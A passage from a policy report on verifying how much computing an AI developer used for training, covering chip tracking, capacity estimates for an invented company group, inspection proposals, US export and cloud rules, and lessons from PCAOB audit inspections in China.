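In early December 2026 the bill was not yet law, but congressional leaders agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill, which has passed every year for the last half century, according to Eastland in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*.

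### Objections from host states and manufacturers

A host government may see American location software as a means of surveillance or control. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over suspected tracking and remote shutdown functions in its H20 chip. Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors. A location check doesn't need a shutdown function, and it can give a rough area without revealing the exact building. But the government has to trust that the installed software does nothing more. Independent experts could inspect the code, and the host could run some of the landmark servers. Inspectors in the Gulf could also view the detailed building list on site rather than take a copy that an attacker might steal.

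Host governments can also complain that cooperation goes only one way. Singaporean authorities held the passport of Megaspeed's chief executive for eight months while they sought American help in tracing server shipments. Two unnamed sources described that help as limited, according to RedState's *Commerce Praises Lutnick While Dodging the Biggest Question in the Nvidia Scandal* (2026). RedState is a partisan website, so its report deserves some caution. Either way, a country that lets American officials inspect its data centres should get the sales records and serial numbers its own police need.

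The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, says Nvidia's representatives privately told him the company could meet the requirements, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster has nothing in writing, but Nvidia's decision to require location software supports his account. The association has a stronger case for calling the system untested, since a working prototype does not show how well millions of chips would resist determined smugglers.

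Cost is a weaker objection. Avellar and Grunewald cite estimates of less than $1 million to develop the firmware and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year to run the landmark servers. By comparison, one rack of 72 GB300 chips costs about $3.2 million at the declared value of Megaspeed's imports.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has also argued that its largest systems are too heavy to smuggle easily, since a Blackwell rack weighs nearly two tonnes. In August 2026 Taiwanese prosecutors charged nine people, including an Nvidia employee, over the alleged smuggling of 74 Blackwell servers to China. The Business Times reports that one defendant sent a text message about a delivery, asking for the driver to prepare a forklift.

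## Checking what the chips were used for

The number of chips a group has limits how much training it could have done. The examiner can compare that limit with the training runs the group has declared, and ask what the chips were used for the rest of the time. The answer is hard to check because a chip looks the same from outside whether it is being used to train a model, answer customers' queries or forecast the weather.

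### Comparing declared training with capacity

The estimate takes one multiplication:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

Peak speed is the most calculation a chip can do in a second. Utilisation is the share of that speed that goes into useful training, which is well below 100% because chips spend time waiting for data and for results from other chips. For the Emirati subsidiary's 10,000 chips, assume a peak of 9.89×10^14 FLOP per second, 40% utilisation and 90 days, or 7,776,000 seconds:

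10,000 × 9.89×10^14 × 0.4 × 7,776,000 ≈ 3.1×10^25 FLOP

The subsidiary declared 2.0×10^25 FLOP, which leaves 1.1×10^25 unexplained. If all of that went into the model on sale, the group's total would rise from 9.6×10^25 to about 1.07×10^26, above California's threshold.

Utilisation is the least reliable number in the calculation. At 26% there would be no gap, and at a little over 31% the group would reach the threshold. The subsidiary therefore has a reason to say that its engineers use the chips inefficiently. To check, the examiner can run the same code on a few hundred chips and compare its speed with the training speed in the logs. This test may overstate utilisation, since larger clusters usually lose more time to communication.

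The peak speed also needs checking, because the figure above is for 16-bit numbers. An H100 can do about twice as many calculations per second with 8-bit numbers, which some developers use to save time. To get a firm upper limit, an examiner would have to assume 8-bit numbers and 100% utilisation. That gives about 1.5×10^26 FLOP, which is almost eight times what the subsidiary declared and would rule out very little.

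By the same formula, the Singapore affiliate's 2,000 chips could perform about 0.62×10^25 FLOP in 90 days. The affiliate declared 0.6×10^25 FLOP for later training, which would leave almost none of that for the experiments it also runs. If it had the chips for only 90 days, it probably did some of its work on chips missing from the inventory. The declaration is easy to believe if it rented them for a year, so the examiner needs the dates in the lease.

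A second estimate uses the model's size and the amount of text it was trained on. Training takes roughly six operations per weight for each token of text: two to process the token and four to work out how to adjust the weights. If the group's model uses 400 billion weights for each token, 2.0×10^25 FLOP would be enough for about 8.3 trillion tokens. The examiner can get the number of weights from a checkpoint and the number of tokens from the data records. This estimate doesn't depend on utilisation, so it is a good check on a declared run, but it can't reveal a run that the subsidiary left out.

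### Innocent explanations for the gap

The whole Emirati cluster would take about 32 days to perform the unexplained 1.1×10^25 FLOP. Less than 12 days of extra training would be enough to take the group over California's threshold, so the examiner has to account for most of those 32 days.

| Explanation | Evidence that would support it | Does it add to the model's training compute? |
|---|---|---|
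| The chips were idle | Hourly power readings, delivery and repair records | No |
| They ran less efficiently than assumed | Training speed in the logs, a repeat test with the same code | No |
| They served users | Request logs, customers' bills, outgoing network traffic | Not unless the group trained on the answers |
| Some training runs failed | Error logs, abandoned checkpoints | Depends on the counting rules |
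| Another company used them | A contract, payments, that company's own records | No, but it may add to another model's |

Power readings are the best evidence of whether the chips sat idle, because the utility keeps its own copy. The cluster draws about 14 megawatts at full load, so a month without work would appear as a long drop. If the readings stayed at 14 megawatts for all 90 days, it would be hard to believe that the chips had been idle. Power readings are less useful for telling training from serving, although the power used for serving often rises and falls with user demand over the day, while a training run's is fairly steady.

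Failed runs leave traces too. If the subsidiary says it spent a month on failed runs, it should have the abandoned checkpoints or a good explanation for deleting them. Separately, sources disagree on whether those runs count. Casper and colleagues would include discarded versions of the model, but the Frontier Model Forum would not.

Several explanations may be partly true. The chips might have been idle for ten days, served users for twelve and repeated work after crashes for another ten. The examiner should ask for a timeline that shows what every group of chips was doing each day, because separate explanations can cover the same days and seem to account for more time than they do.

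### Repeating parts of the training

The subsidiary writes most of these logs itself. An early design for checking them came from Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, whose title refers to a language model from DeepMind. Shavit compares the problem to nuclear inspection, where the same centrifuges can make fuel for a power station or material for a bomb. The proposed system works like this:

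1. Built-in software on each chip saves a hash of the weights in the chip's memory at random moments, for example once every ten days on average. Large models don't fit on one chip, so each hash covers only part of the model.
2. The developer keeps a record of every training run, including its settings, its data in order and regular checkpoints.
3. An inspector picks chips at random, checks their serial numbers, looks for signs of tampering and reads the saved hashes.
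4. The developer has to show which run produced each hash.
5. A computer that both sides trust, with no connection to the outside, repeats a few short stretches of that run. It starts from one checkpoint, trains on the recorded data and compares the result with the next checkpoint.

The moments have to be random, since otherwise the developer could load different weights just before each one. The comparison in the last step has to allow a margin, because small differences in the hardware make two runs diverge even with the same data and settings.

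The inspector would need to check only a few chips. The unexplained work in the Emirates is equivalent to about 3,600 chips running for 90 days. If those chips trained an undeclared model, each would save about nine hashes in that time. An inspector who checked seven of the 10,000 chips at random would have about a 95% chance of finding a hash that no declared run could have produced.

Shavit calculates how many checks much larger stocks of chips would need. If a company owned 100,000 H100s and the law limited runs to about 1.3×10^26 FLOP, inspecting some 60 chips a year would give a 90% chance of catching a run at least twice that size within 30 days of its end. To police a limit of 10^25 FLOP on ten million faster chips around the world, an agency would need about 232 inspectors, compared with the 280 that the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021.

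Repeating the training takes more computation than reading the hashes. A full repeat would take as much as the original run, and repeating even 1% of the declared Emirati training would occupy 100 H100s for about two months. The developer also has to store the checkpoints until the inspector has finished, and each one can take up terabytes.

The main weakness is that a developer might forge a training record that still leads to the right weights. Researchers have already fooled earlier versions of the re-running test, which were designed instead to prove who owns a model. The Emirati subsidiary would find this easier than an outsider, since it has the true record to work from and might spend more on the forgery than on the training. It could also present one long run as several short ones. Shavit would make such deception harder by requiring every run to start from random weights that an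 inspector can reproduce, and requiring developers to lodge a hash of their data and settings before training begins. But developers can't hash the data in advance if the model generates it during training, as in reinforcement learning, where a model learns from scores on its own attempts. Developers often use that method in the later stages of training, which the invented group carries out in Singapore.

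Many chips already in use lack the security features that the system needs, and some do scientific work unrelated to AI. Shavit would exempt a share of the chips until someone finds a reliable way to recognise large training runs, but a developer could use the exempt chips to hide such a run.

An auditor can still use part of the method today. The contract can require the subsidiary to keep full training records, give hashes of them to an outside party at regular intervals, and rerun parts of the training that the auditor chooses. This would test whether the declared 2.0×10^25 FLOP of training happened as described. Without hashes from the chips, it wouldn't show what else the chips were used for.

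### Watching the cluster from outside

Later proposals try to depend less on the chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six layers of checks for a treaty between states that don't trust each other. The three technical layers are security features in the chips, taps on the network between them, and sensors that measure things such as power use. The other three are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and the work of intelligence agencies. Each layer should be able to detect violations by itself, so a state would have to defeat all six. The working paper draws on 18 expert interviews and had not yet been peer reviewed. It covers only projects that use thousands of chips for months.

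A network tap is a device, inspected by both sides, that copies the data passing between servers. Secure computers then check whether the data fits the work that the owner declared. Chips training one large model have to exchange results constantly, which makes training detectable in this data. If the Emirati subsidiary said that 4,000 of its chips were being used to answer customers' queries, but they were exchanging the updates typical of training, the tap could reveal the mismatch.

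Owners could add some kinds of tap to existing clusters, which is a big advantage over replacing the chips. The strongest versions would need new hardware next to the chips. Baker and colleagues say researchers still have to build suitable taps and work out how to prove from the recorded data that a cluster did only the declared work. An owner might disguise the traffic or route it around the tap, so inspectors would also have to check the cabling.

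The sensor method is a stricter form of the capacity calculation. Power meters and other instruments estimate how much work the cluster did in total. Secure chips rerun a sample of the declared jobs to confirm that they are real and to measure how much computing they need. If the declared jobs account for less work than the instruments' estimate, the owner has to explain the difference.

This method could fail if the owner declared wasteful code. Suppose the subsidiary could finish the declared training in 58 days with its real program, but gave inspectors a slower version that needed all 90. The repeat test would produce the right weights, the power readings would fit, and the subsidiary would have gained a month for another run. To catch this, inspectors would need to know how efficiently a good engineer could have run the same training. Baker and colleagues consider this an open research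 problem, so the 40% in the capacity formula will also remain debatable for some time.

### Signed records from the chips

Chips could also sign a record of their own work. Sealed test environments already use hardware signatures to show which program produced a test result. Baker and colleagues describe a version in which each chip would sign a certificate for every job, stating which code and data produced which model, or which model produced which answers. The chip would start only with approved built-in software, so the owner could not switch the certificates off or selectively delete them.

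A complete set of certificates would show what each chip did during the missing month without revealing the training data to the examiner, who could use a secure program to add up the FLOPs. No outside measurement could give as much detail.

Developers have built parts of this. Nvidia, Huawei and Google have announced or released chips with some of the necessary security features, and a limited tool for signing training certificates is openly available. Britain's AI Security Institute has used such features for confidential safety tests in a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software. The pilot is evidence that the two sides of a test can protect their secrets from each other, but it did not try to account for everything a large cluster had done.

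The features themselves may not be secure enough. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security module that had a high official certification. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities discovered in 2024 in its own and its rival AMD's protection systems. Manufacturers can fix some flaws with new software, but hardware flaws are usually permanent, and removing them could mean replacing millions of chips. The owner also has the chips in its building and can attack them for as long as it likes. If the United States and China were checking each other, each would also worry that the other's manufacturers had built in a way round the system.

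A more drastic proposal is a chip that stops working without regular permission from the inspectors. That would make hidden clusters useless after a while, but it would also let a foreign government shut down a country's AI industry. Baker and colleagues mention two safeguards. Refusing permission could require the agreement of several parties, or the owner could issue its own permissions while the inspectors only watched. The second seems much more likely to satisfy a host such as the UAE, which would otherwise be giving another state the power to shut down its data centres.

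### Rechecking answers

If the Emirati subsidiary says its chips were serving users during the missing month, the examiner can test a sample of the answers. For this to work, the subsidiary must have recorded the prompt, answer, model version and settings for each request as it answered, and regularly lodged a hash of these records with someone outside the group. The examiner picks records at random and reruns the requests on a trusted machine. If the declared model would be very unlikely to give some of the recorded answers, this suggests that the records are false or that the chips were running something else.

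The volume of requests is also evidence. Serving takes about two operations per weight for each token, so 1.1×10^25 FLOP could process about 14 trillion tokens with a model that uses 400 billion weights per token. Chips normally work less efficiently when serving than when training, so the real figure could be several times lower. Even so, the logs and customers' bills should show trillions of tokens for the month, far more than a few thousand genuine answers would account for.

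Two technical problems remain. A model's answers normally vary, and the examiner has to allow for this, as when comparing a tested model with the public service. The prompts may also contain private information, such as the hospital's questions about its patients, and that information would have to stay inside a secure system.

The examiner should also find out where the answers went. A developer can have one model write millions of answers and train another model on them. This work looks like serving, and a recheck would confirm every answer, but under Casper and colleagues' rules it counts towards the second model's training. Payments from outside customers help distinguish the two uses, because a company producing its own training data has no customer to bill for it.

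### Which methods are ready

According to Baker and colleagues, someone determined to cheat could probably get round the technical layers until research has made substantial progress. Methods that rely on people need much less preparation. An engineer in Abu Dhabi will probably remember what 10,000 chips were doing for a month, and several people interviewed separately will find it difficult to keep their stories consistent. But these methods work less well when only a few loyal employees know about a hidden run.

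Treaty proposals also assume powers that most examiners don't have. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* assumes that governments strongly want an agreement. It uses training compute as a stand-in for danger because, according to the paper, researchers don't yet understand AI safety well enough to verify more direct rules. A private auditor of the invented group can't order anyone to install network taps or new chip software. For now, the auditor would have to combine the capacity calculation with power readings, customers' bills, selected re-runs and interviews, and report the total as a range.

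### What a cloud provider can see

The parent did its share of the training on rented American chips, so its cloud provider has the best outside record. At the same speed and utilisation as in the Emirates, 7.0×10^25 FLOP would take about 49 million chip-hours, or roughly 23,000 H100s for 90 days. Cloud companies charge by the hour, so the bill is a good check on the declaration.

A provider knows who pays, which chips the customer uses and for how long. It can also measure how much power the chips use and how much data they exchange. It can often guess from this that a customer is training a large model, because training such a model keeps thousands of chips working together for weeks. It usually can't tell what the model is for. Many customers encrypt their data, and some chips can keep it encrypted even while processing it. This protects trade secrets but also prevents the provider from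 checking what the chips are used for.

The provider may not know who the real customer is. A company can rent 5,000 chips and resell the time, or train a model for a client whose name never appears in the rental contract. If the real customer breaks a rule, an investigator has to decide whether the provider was careless, complicit or deceived. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring providers to report suspicious work. A provider that reported it would probably be innocent, and one that should have noticed but said nothing would come under suspicion itself.

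### Proposals to identify cloud customers

In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed a rule that would make American cloud companies verify the identity of their foreign customers and those customers' real owners. The companies would also have to tell the department when a foreign customer trained a large model that could help with cyberattacks. The reporting duty came from an executive order by President Biden, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. The identification duty comes from a separate order that Trump signed in January 2021.

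The proposed rule would miss most of the invented group. The parent is American, so its provider would not have to treat it as a foreign customer. The Singapore affiliate is foreign, but it rents from a Singapore company, and the rule would cover that company only if it were reselling an American provider's services.

A bill from June 2026, the Cloud Security Act, is milder. It would let cloud companies voluntarily tell the Commerce Department about suspected misuse by foreign adversaries, according to IANS' *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026). This could help a provider that wants to report a customer but fears a lawsuit, though it would do little about one that wants to keep the customer's business.

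The Remote Access Security Act would give BIS clear authority over rented computing. The House of Representatives passed it by 369 votes to 22 on January 12, 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). Senators Dave McCormick and Ron Wyden had introduced a Senate version in December 2025, but the bill had still not become law in mid-November 2026. It will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless the Senate acts. Congress may reach the same goal through the AI Overwatch Act, one of the bills its leaders agreed to attach to the annual defence bill, which also has provisions on remote access by Chinese companies, as Eastland reports.

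### The November 2026 rule on remote access

Without waiting for Congress, BIS issued a rule in November 2026 that requires a licence for advanced chips if the supplier knows they are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that gives companies from China and other restricted countries computing power above a set limit. The limit is 12,000,000 units of "total processing performance", a measure that combines a chip's speed with the size of the numbers it works on. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), citing TechCrunch, equates this to about 750 H100s. At 40% utilisation, 750 H100s would perform about 0.94×10^25 FLOP in a year, just under the EU's threshold for a model with systemic risk.

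Under the rule, chips already in a foreign data centre can need a new authorisation if their use changes, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Data centres that were already serving restricted companies above the limit have 90 days from November 19, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence. The limit applies to linked data centres together, so an operator can't avoid it by splitting one training job between two sites. A customer might still avoid it by renting 700 chips from each of several unconnected operators under different names.

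Suppliers must ask foreign data centres how they check their customers' ownership. If a data centre won't or can't answer, BIS will presume the supplier knows of a forbidden use unless the supplier resolves the doubt, according to the law firm Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Katten advises data centres to write audit rights into customer contracts and to track the computing power they give each group of related customers. An outside auditor could also use those records.

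The rule also applies when a company outside the restricted countries trains a model for a restricted company or supplies one to it, so the gap in the Emirates matters to BIS. If the subsidiary used the unexplained 1.1×10^25 FLOP to train a model for a Chinese client, it gave that client the equivalent of 3,600 chips for 90 days, almost five times the limit. American ownership would not exempt the subsidiary, since WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) finds no exception for data centres that American companies operate.

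One exemption will be hard to police. A data centre may provide any amount of computing for a "commercial recommender system", such as the software that picks products or videos for users, if that is all the data centre does. But the same chips could also train a language model, and the capacity formula gives the same result for either use. A supplier would need some of the evidence discussed above to be confident that the exemption applied. Katten notes that the rule's introduction seems to require a licence for such systems after 90 days, so the exemption's scope is also unclear.

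Courts may also have to decide whether BIS had the power to make the rule, which departs from its earlier advice to cloud companies. WilmerHale points out that BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it believed it needed a new law.

The rule also repealed the AI Diffusion Rule, including the licence requirement for exporting the weights of the largest unpublished models. The group's weights therefore no longer need a licence under the Diffusion Rule to leave the UAE, even if the audit raises the compute total above 10^26 FLOP. The repeal also ended the Data Center Validated End User programme, so examiners now have to look for similar inventory and inspection terms in individual licences and contracts.

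### Chinese developers in South-East Asia

The rule is aimed at arrangements like those of Alibaba and ByteDance, which reportedly train models in South-East Asian data centres that other companies own. In a smaller case, INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, reportedly got access to about 2,300 Nvidia chips by renting servers in Indonesia under a contract worth about $100 million. Telepolis.pl's *USA przykręcają śrubę Chinom. To ich zaboli*, which cites the Wall Street Journal, says the Indonesian operator bought the chips only after finding the Chinese customer.

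An inspector who visited that data centre could have found every chip in its declared place. The inspector would have learned more from the customer's contract and the date of the chip order, which together suggest who the chips were for. Under the new rule, a supplier that knew about the customer would need a licence, because 2,300 of these chips are well above the limit.

Host governments may soon have useful records of their own. Malaysia's trade minister said in November 2026 that data centres there would have to disclose their imports of AI chips and their power use, according to The Vanguard USA. An examiner with both figures could estimate how much computing a site had done and compare that with the amount customers said they had bought.

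## Relying on another country's auditors and regulators

Host governments, local auditors and foreign safety institutes may already have evidence that an examiner would struggle to collect. For example, Malaysia is about to require data centres to disclose their chip imports, and an auditor in Singapore can visit a building that an official from Brussels may not enter. Relying on these bodies' work saves time and avoids some legal conflicts, but the examiner then depends on people who follow different rules, answer to another government or are paid by the developer.

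### What to check before using someone else's work

The examiner should first find out what the other auditor or regulator examined. A BIS officer who counts 10,000 chips in the Emirates does not check what the chips computed, and a test of one version of a model is weak evidence about the next version. The examiner also needs to know who chose and paid the other auditor, whether its staff had the right skills, and what the company withheld from them.

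It matters even more whether the examiner can read the other auditor's working papers, which record what the auditor checked, how, and with what result. With these papers, the examiner can repeat part of the work instead of relying only on the opinion given in a certificate.

| Existing work on the invented group | What it could support | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| BIS visit to the Emirati data centre | The number of chips there on one day | Date, serial numbers, whether the officer finished the count |
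| Local auditor's review of the Singapore job logs | The declared 0.6×10^25 FLOP | Who paid, how the auditor chose the jobs, whether the landlord's power readings agree |
| British institute's test of the model | What the model could do | Hash of the weights, whether the safeguards were on, number of attempts |
| Financial audit of the Emirati subsidiary | That it owns the chips and bills its parent for computing | Accounting date, sales within the group |

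If local law keeps the audit papers in the country, the examiner can still pick 20 jobs at random from the Singapore logs and ask the local auditor to explain each one on a video call, which a competent auditor should be able to do.

### How financial auditors examine a foreign subsidiary

The auditor of a multinational company usually relies on local firms, often from its own international network, rather than visiting every subsidiary itself. It then signs one opinion on the whole group. International Standard on Auditing 600 (Revised) sets the rules for these group audits. Many countries apply it to financial years beginning on or after December 15, 2023.

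The group auditor decides which parts of the group to examine based on where a serious error is most likely. It confirms that each local auditor is independent, competent and has enough time. Closer supervision can make up for some inexperience, but if a local auditor is not independent, the group auditor has to get the evidence another way. The group auditor then instructs the local auditor, discusses the risks with them and decides which working papers to review. Its report normally doesn't mention the local firms, because the group auditor alone is responsible for the opinion.

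American rules for listed companies allow two arrangements. The lead auditor can supervise the foreign firm and take responsibility for its work, as under the international standard. Or it can divide responsibility with the foreign firm, which then answers for its own part of the audit. In that case, the lead auditor's report must disclose that another firm audited part of the group and how large that part was. The lead auditor must still do enough of the work itself, and it ordinarily can't lead if the firms it divides responsibility with audit more than half of the group's assets or revenue.

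Whether an AI group's auditor does enough of the work itself to lead the audit depends on the measure used. An auditor in California who examined only the parent would cover 7.0×10^25 of the 9.6×10^25 FLOP of declared training compute, or 73%, but none of the 12,000 chips in the inventory, which are all abroad. A rule based only on training compute would let this auditor lead the audit without visiting either foreign site.

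Group auditors also have to prevent small errors from adding up to a large one, so they give each local auditor a lower error limit than the limit for the whole group. The invented group's declared total of 9.6×10^25 FLOP is 0.4×10^25 below California's threshold. If auditors in California, the Emirates and Singapore each accepted an error of that size in the company they examined, the true total could be (9.6 + 3 × 0.4)×10^25 = 10.8×10^25 FLOP, which is 0.8×10^25 above the threshold.

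If the lead auditor divided the 0.4×10^25 equally among the three auditors, each could accept an error of about 0.13×10^25. That is 22% of Singapore's declared compute but less than 2% of the parent's. Statisticians might allow larger limits because independent errors partly cancel out, but these errors may not, since all three companies have the same reason to understate their compute.

In 2022, some Chinese companies were looking for American auditors. *SEC warns auditors of risks in taking on Chinese clients*, by Nicodemus, reports that the acting chief accountant of the SEC, which regulates American stock markets, warned audit firms to make sure they could see previous audits and working papers before accepting such clients. An AI developer could likewise hire an auditor in a convenient country while keeping its logs in another country where the auditor can't easily get access to them.

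### American inspectors and Chinese audit firms

Someone also has to check the foreign auditors. After accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) in 2002 to inspect the firms that audit companies listed in the United States. Foreign firms must also register with the board if they sign such audits or do a substantial part of the work, such as auditing a subsidiary with at least 20% of the group's assets or revenue. The board's inspectors choose a few of a firm's audits, read the working papers and judge whether the auditor had enough evidence for its opinion.

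The PCAOB works in more than 50 jurisdictions. For over a decade, China did not let it fully inspect audit firms in the mainland or Hong Kong. Chinese officials cited national sovereignty and state secrets, and Chinese audit firms said that handing over their papers would break the law. Chinese companies continued to raise money in New York with accounts that American inspectors could not check.

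In July 2011 an American delegation went to Beijing to discuss the dispute. James Doty, then the PCAOB's chairman, called the meeting the beginning of "accelerated efforts", according to the Journal of Accountancy. That year Deloitte's Shanghai firm refused to give the SEC its papers on Longtop, a Chinese software company accused of fraud. The SEC brought a case against the Chinese affiliates of the four largest accounting networks. A judge barred them from auditing American-listed companies for six months, but the ban never took effect, and the four firms settled in 2015 for $500,000 each.

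A 2013 agreement let the United States and China exchange audit working papers for investigations of suspected misconduct. WilmerHale's *PCAOB and China Reach Agreement on Sharing Information* notes that it did not provide for inspections. This was a serious limitation, because regulators use inspections to find bad audits that nobody yet suspects.

### The delisting law

A scandal at Luckin Coffee, a Chinese café chain listed on Nasdaq, changed American politics on this issue. In April 2020 the company disclosed that staff had invented about $310 million of sales. The next month, the Senate unanimously passed a delisting bill. China then reportedly offered a trial joint inspection of a state-owned company (Nicodemus, 2020), but Congress still passed the bill, which became law in December 2020 as the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act.

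Under the act, the PCAOB decides each year whether a foreign government is preventing full inspections. If it finds this three years in a row, the SEC must ban trading in the companies whose auditors the PCAOB can't inspect. The penalty therefore falls on the companies that want American investors, although their government is refusing access.

The PCAOB made its first finding against mainland China and Hong Kong in December 2021, so a ban could have begun in 2024. The Senate had already voted to shorten the period before a ban from three years to two, which would have allowed a ban in 2023. Congress did not enact the shorter period until December 29, 2022, after China had given access, but Chinese negotiators had known about the proposal for more than a year.

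### The August 2022 agreement

The PCAOB signed the agreement with China's securities regulator and finance ministry on August 26, 2022. According to the PCAOB's *Fact Sheet* (2022), it had three main terms:

- The PCAOB alone chooses the firms, audits and possible violations to examine, without consulting the Chinese authorities.
- Its inspectors see complete working papers and can keep the information they need.
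- They can interview and take testimony from everyone involved in an audit.

The agreement also lets the PCAOB pass its findings to the SEC, according to Jones Day's *US and Chinese Regulators Sign Agreement on Access to Audit Materials* (2022). Without this provision, inspectors who found a fraud might have been unable to report it to the agency that could punish the company.

Complete access to the papers had been one of the hardest points in the negotiations. The two sides agreed on a "view only" procedure for some sensitive data, such as personal information, which let inspectors read the data without redactions but restricted them from taking it away. Accounting Today's *PCAOB signs pact with China to allow audit inspections* quotes the SEC's chairman as saying the PCAOB had used the same method in other countries.

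The Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-China Auditing Agreement and Issues for Congress* gives reasons to doubt the agreement. China's regulator stressed that inspectors would examine the auditors and not the listed companies, and China might use this distinction to withhold information about the companies or resist the inspection of certain firms.

### The first inspections

The PCAOB tested the agreement before deciding whether China had complied. It sent more than 30 staff to Hong Kong for nine weeks between September and November 2022. The PCAOB said the team was over twice the usual size and stayed about three weeks longer than normal. The team inspected two firms, KPMG Huazhen from mainland China and PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC) in Hong Kong.

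The inspectors deliberately chose the types of audit that China had previously kept from them, including those of large state-owned companies. They began with five audits and added three after learning more from the firms, including one because of something a firm disclosed on the first day. An AI auditor would also need the right to add files during an inspection, which is easy to leave out of a contract. If the auditor found an unfamiliar checkpoint in a job log from Singapore, they would need to be able to request its records.

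Inspectors also tested whether documents could leave China. They asked for one batch halfway through the fieldwork and another at the end, and the Chinese authorities met both deadlines, according to the PCAOB's *Fact Sheet* (2022). Witnesses appeared on the PCAOB's timetable. On December 15, the PCAOB cancelled its findings against China and Hong Kong. Mondaq's *PCAOB Resets the Clock on Delisting for China-Based Companies* explains that this restarted the count towards a trading ban.

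In May 2023, the PCAOB reported serious deficiencies in all four of the KPMG audits and three of the four PwC audits. A serious deficiency here means that the auditor had too little evidence for its opinion, though the company's accounts may still have been correct.

Ho's *PCAOB Chair Williams* reports that the PCAOB expected a deficiency rate of about 40% among all the audits it inspected in 2022, up from 34% the year before. If each of the eight audits had a 40% chance of a serious deficiency, the chance of seven or more failing would be less than 1%, so bad luck is an unlikely explanation. But the inspectors had looked for difficult audits, and the PCAOB said that first inspections in other countries had produced similar results, so the eight audits are poor evidence of how good Chinese auditing was overall.

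The findings at the two firms are better evidence of what inspections can find. The firms had 40% of the market for auditing American-listed companies from mainland China and Hong Kong, according to Rappler (2023). Both belonged to well-known international networks whose names investors had relied on for years. An AI examiner should likewise be careful not to accept a foreign auditor's report just because the firm is well known.

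### Inspections since 2023

The PCAOB returned to Hong Kong in 2023 to inspect the audits of about a dozen companies, including Didi, NetEase and Tencent Music, according to Accounting Today's *PCAOB renews inspections in China as tensions mount*. Later that year it fined PwC's mainland and Hong Kong firms a combined $7 million because staff had shared answers to training tests. Such discipline had been almost impossible before the agreement.

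In October 2026 the PCAOB's chairman, Demetrios Logothetis, watched inspections in Shanghai and met Chinese regulators in Beijing. Caixin's *PCAOB在上海进行审计检查 主席现场观摩* (2026) reports that he was the first head of the PCAOB to visit the mainland to observe inspections. The American side said it would not lower its standards and that cooperation depended on continued full access. China Economic Review's *US top auditor visits China for inspections* (2026) describes the four-day visit as an effort to sustain the agreement as Washington examined it more closely.

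The next month, the PCAOB set up an enforcement unit for audit firms outside the United States. The unit will work with foreign regulators (Umesh, 2026, *PCAOB targets audit risks with five new specialist enforcement units*). The agreement was therefore still working in late 2026, but it could fail quickly. The PCAOB can make a new finding whenever China obstructs an inspection, and two years of such findings would now lead to a trading ban.

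Even full access to the audit firms can still leave parts of a company unchecked. Francine McKenna of the Wharton School said it was unclear whether inspectors had ever selected an audit that included work in Macau, according to Penn Today's *Macau under spotlight amid U.S. inspections of China-based audits*. A company could hide something in the part of the group that inspectors were least likely to choose.

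### Why the threat worked

Roughly 200 companies, worth $1 trillion to $2 trillion, could have lost their American listings, according to the SEC's *PCAOB Agreement with China on Audit Inspections and Investigations*. They could not easily have replaced American investors. The threat was also credible. Regulators who can waive a penalty come under pressure to do so, but the law left the SEC little choice once the PCAOB had made enough findings.

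The timing suggests the delisting law mattered. The SEC began naming companies at risk in March 2022, and in April China's securities regulator started helping with American requests for documents, months before the agreement. However, Chinese share prices had fallen steeply that spring, which gave the government another reason to reassure investors. The law was probably the main cause of the agreement, but it might not have been enough if Chinese markets had been doing better.

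The demand was also limited. The PCAOB wanted to read auditors' papers but did not ask to enter Chinese companies' factories or copy their technology, so China could agree without giving up control of the companies.

The threat had a downside, since five Chinese state-owned companies announced shortly before the agreement that they would leave American exchanges. A regulator that admits companies to its market only if it can inspect them may end up unable to inspect those with the most to hide. Keeping those companies out protects the regulator's own investors, but it would be a poor result for an AI regulator worried about a dangerous model, because the model can do harm from outside the market.

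### What AI audits lack

The PCAOB could call seven audits deficient because auditors, companies and inspectors all knew which standards applied. AI auditors have no such standards. Certifiers can use ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in 2023, to confirm that a company has procedures for managing AI, but a certified company can still report the wrong number of FLOPs. If an examiner in Brussels disagreed with an auditor in Singapore, both might turn out to have followed reasonable methods.

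Financial auditors also belong to a licensed profession. A firm that signs a false opinion can lose its registration and all its listed clients, so it has a strong reason to resist any one client that wants a favourable report. An AI auditor usually has no licence to lose and may depend on a few developers for most of its income.

The closest thing to a stock-market listing is permission to sell a model in a large market. The EU could threaten to fine the hypothetical parent company or keep its model out of Europe, and the parent would probably try hard to produce its subsidiary's logs. But the company might accept a fine of up to 3% of turnover, and even a ban would have little effect on an open-weight model that Europeans have already downloaded.

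The threat also has to affect whoever can grant access. If the UAE's government blocked the examination, a European ban would hurt the Californian parent more than the UAE. BIS has a better bargaining position there because the UAE wants more American chips. The closest equivalent to the delisting law would be a joint approach in which the United States made future chip licences conditional on access for European examiners as well. But the United States has no obvious reason to use its influence to help a European investigation of an American company.

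### Supervisory colleges in banking

Bank supervisors usually rely on each other without threats, because the home and host regulators each need information the other has. A supervisory college is a standing group of the regulators responsible for one international bank, normally chaired by the home regulator. Members share their findings, plan joint work and agree in advance what to do if the bank gets into trouble. Large banks often have a small core college for the most important regulators and a wider one for the rest, because supervisors speak less freely in a meeting of 40 people.

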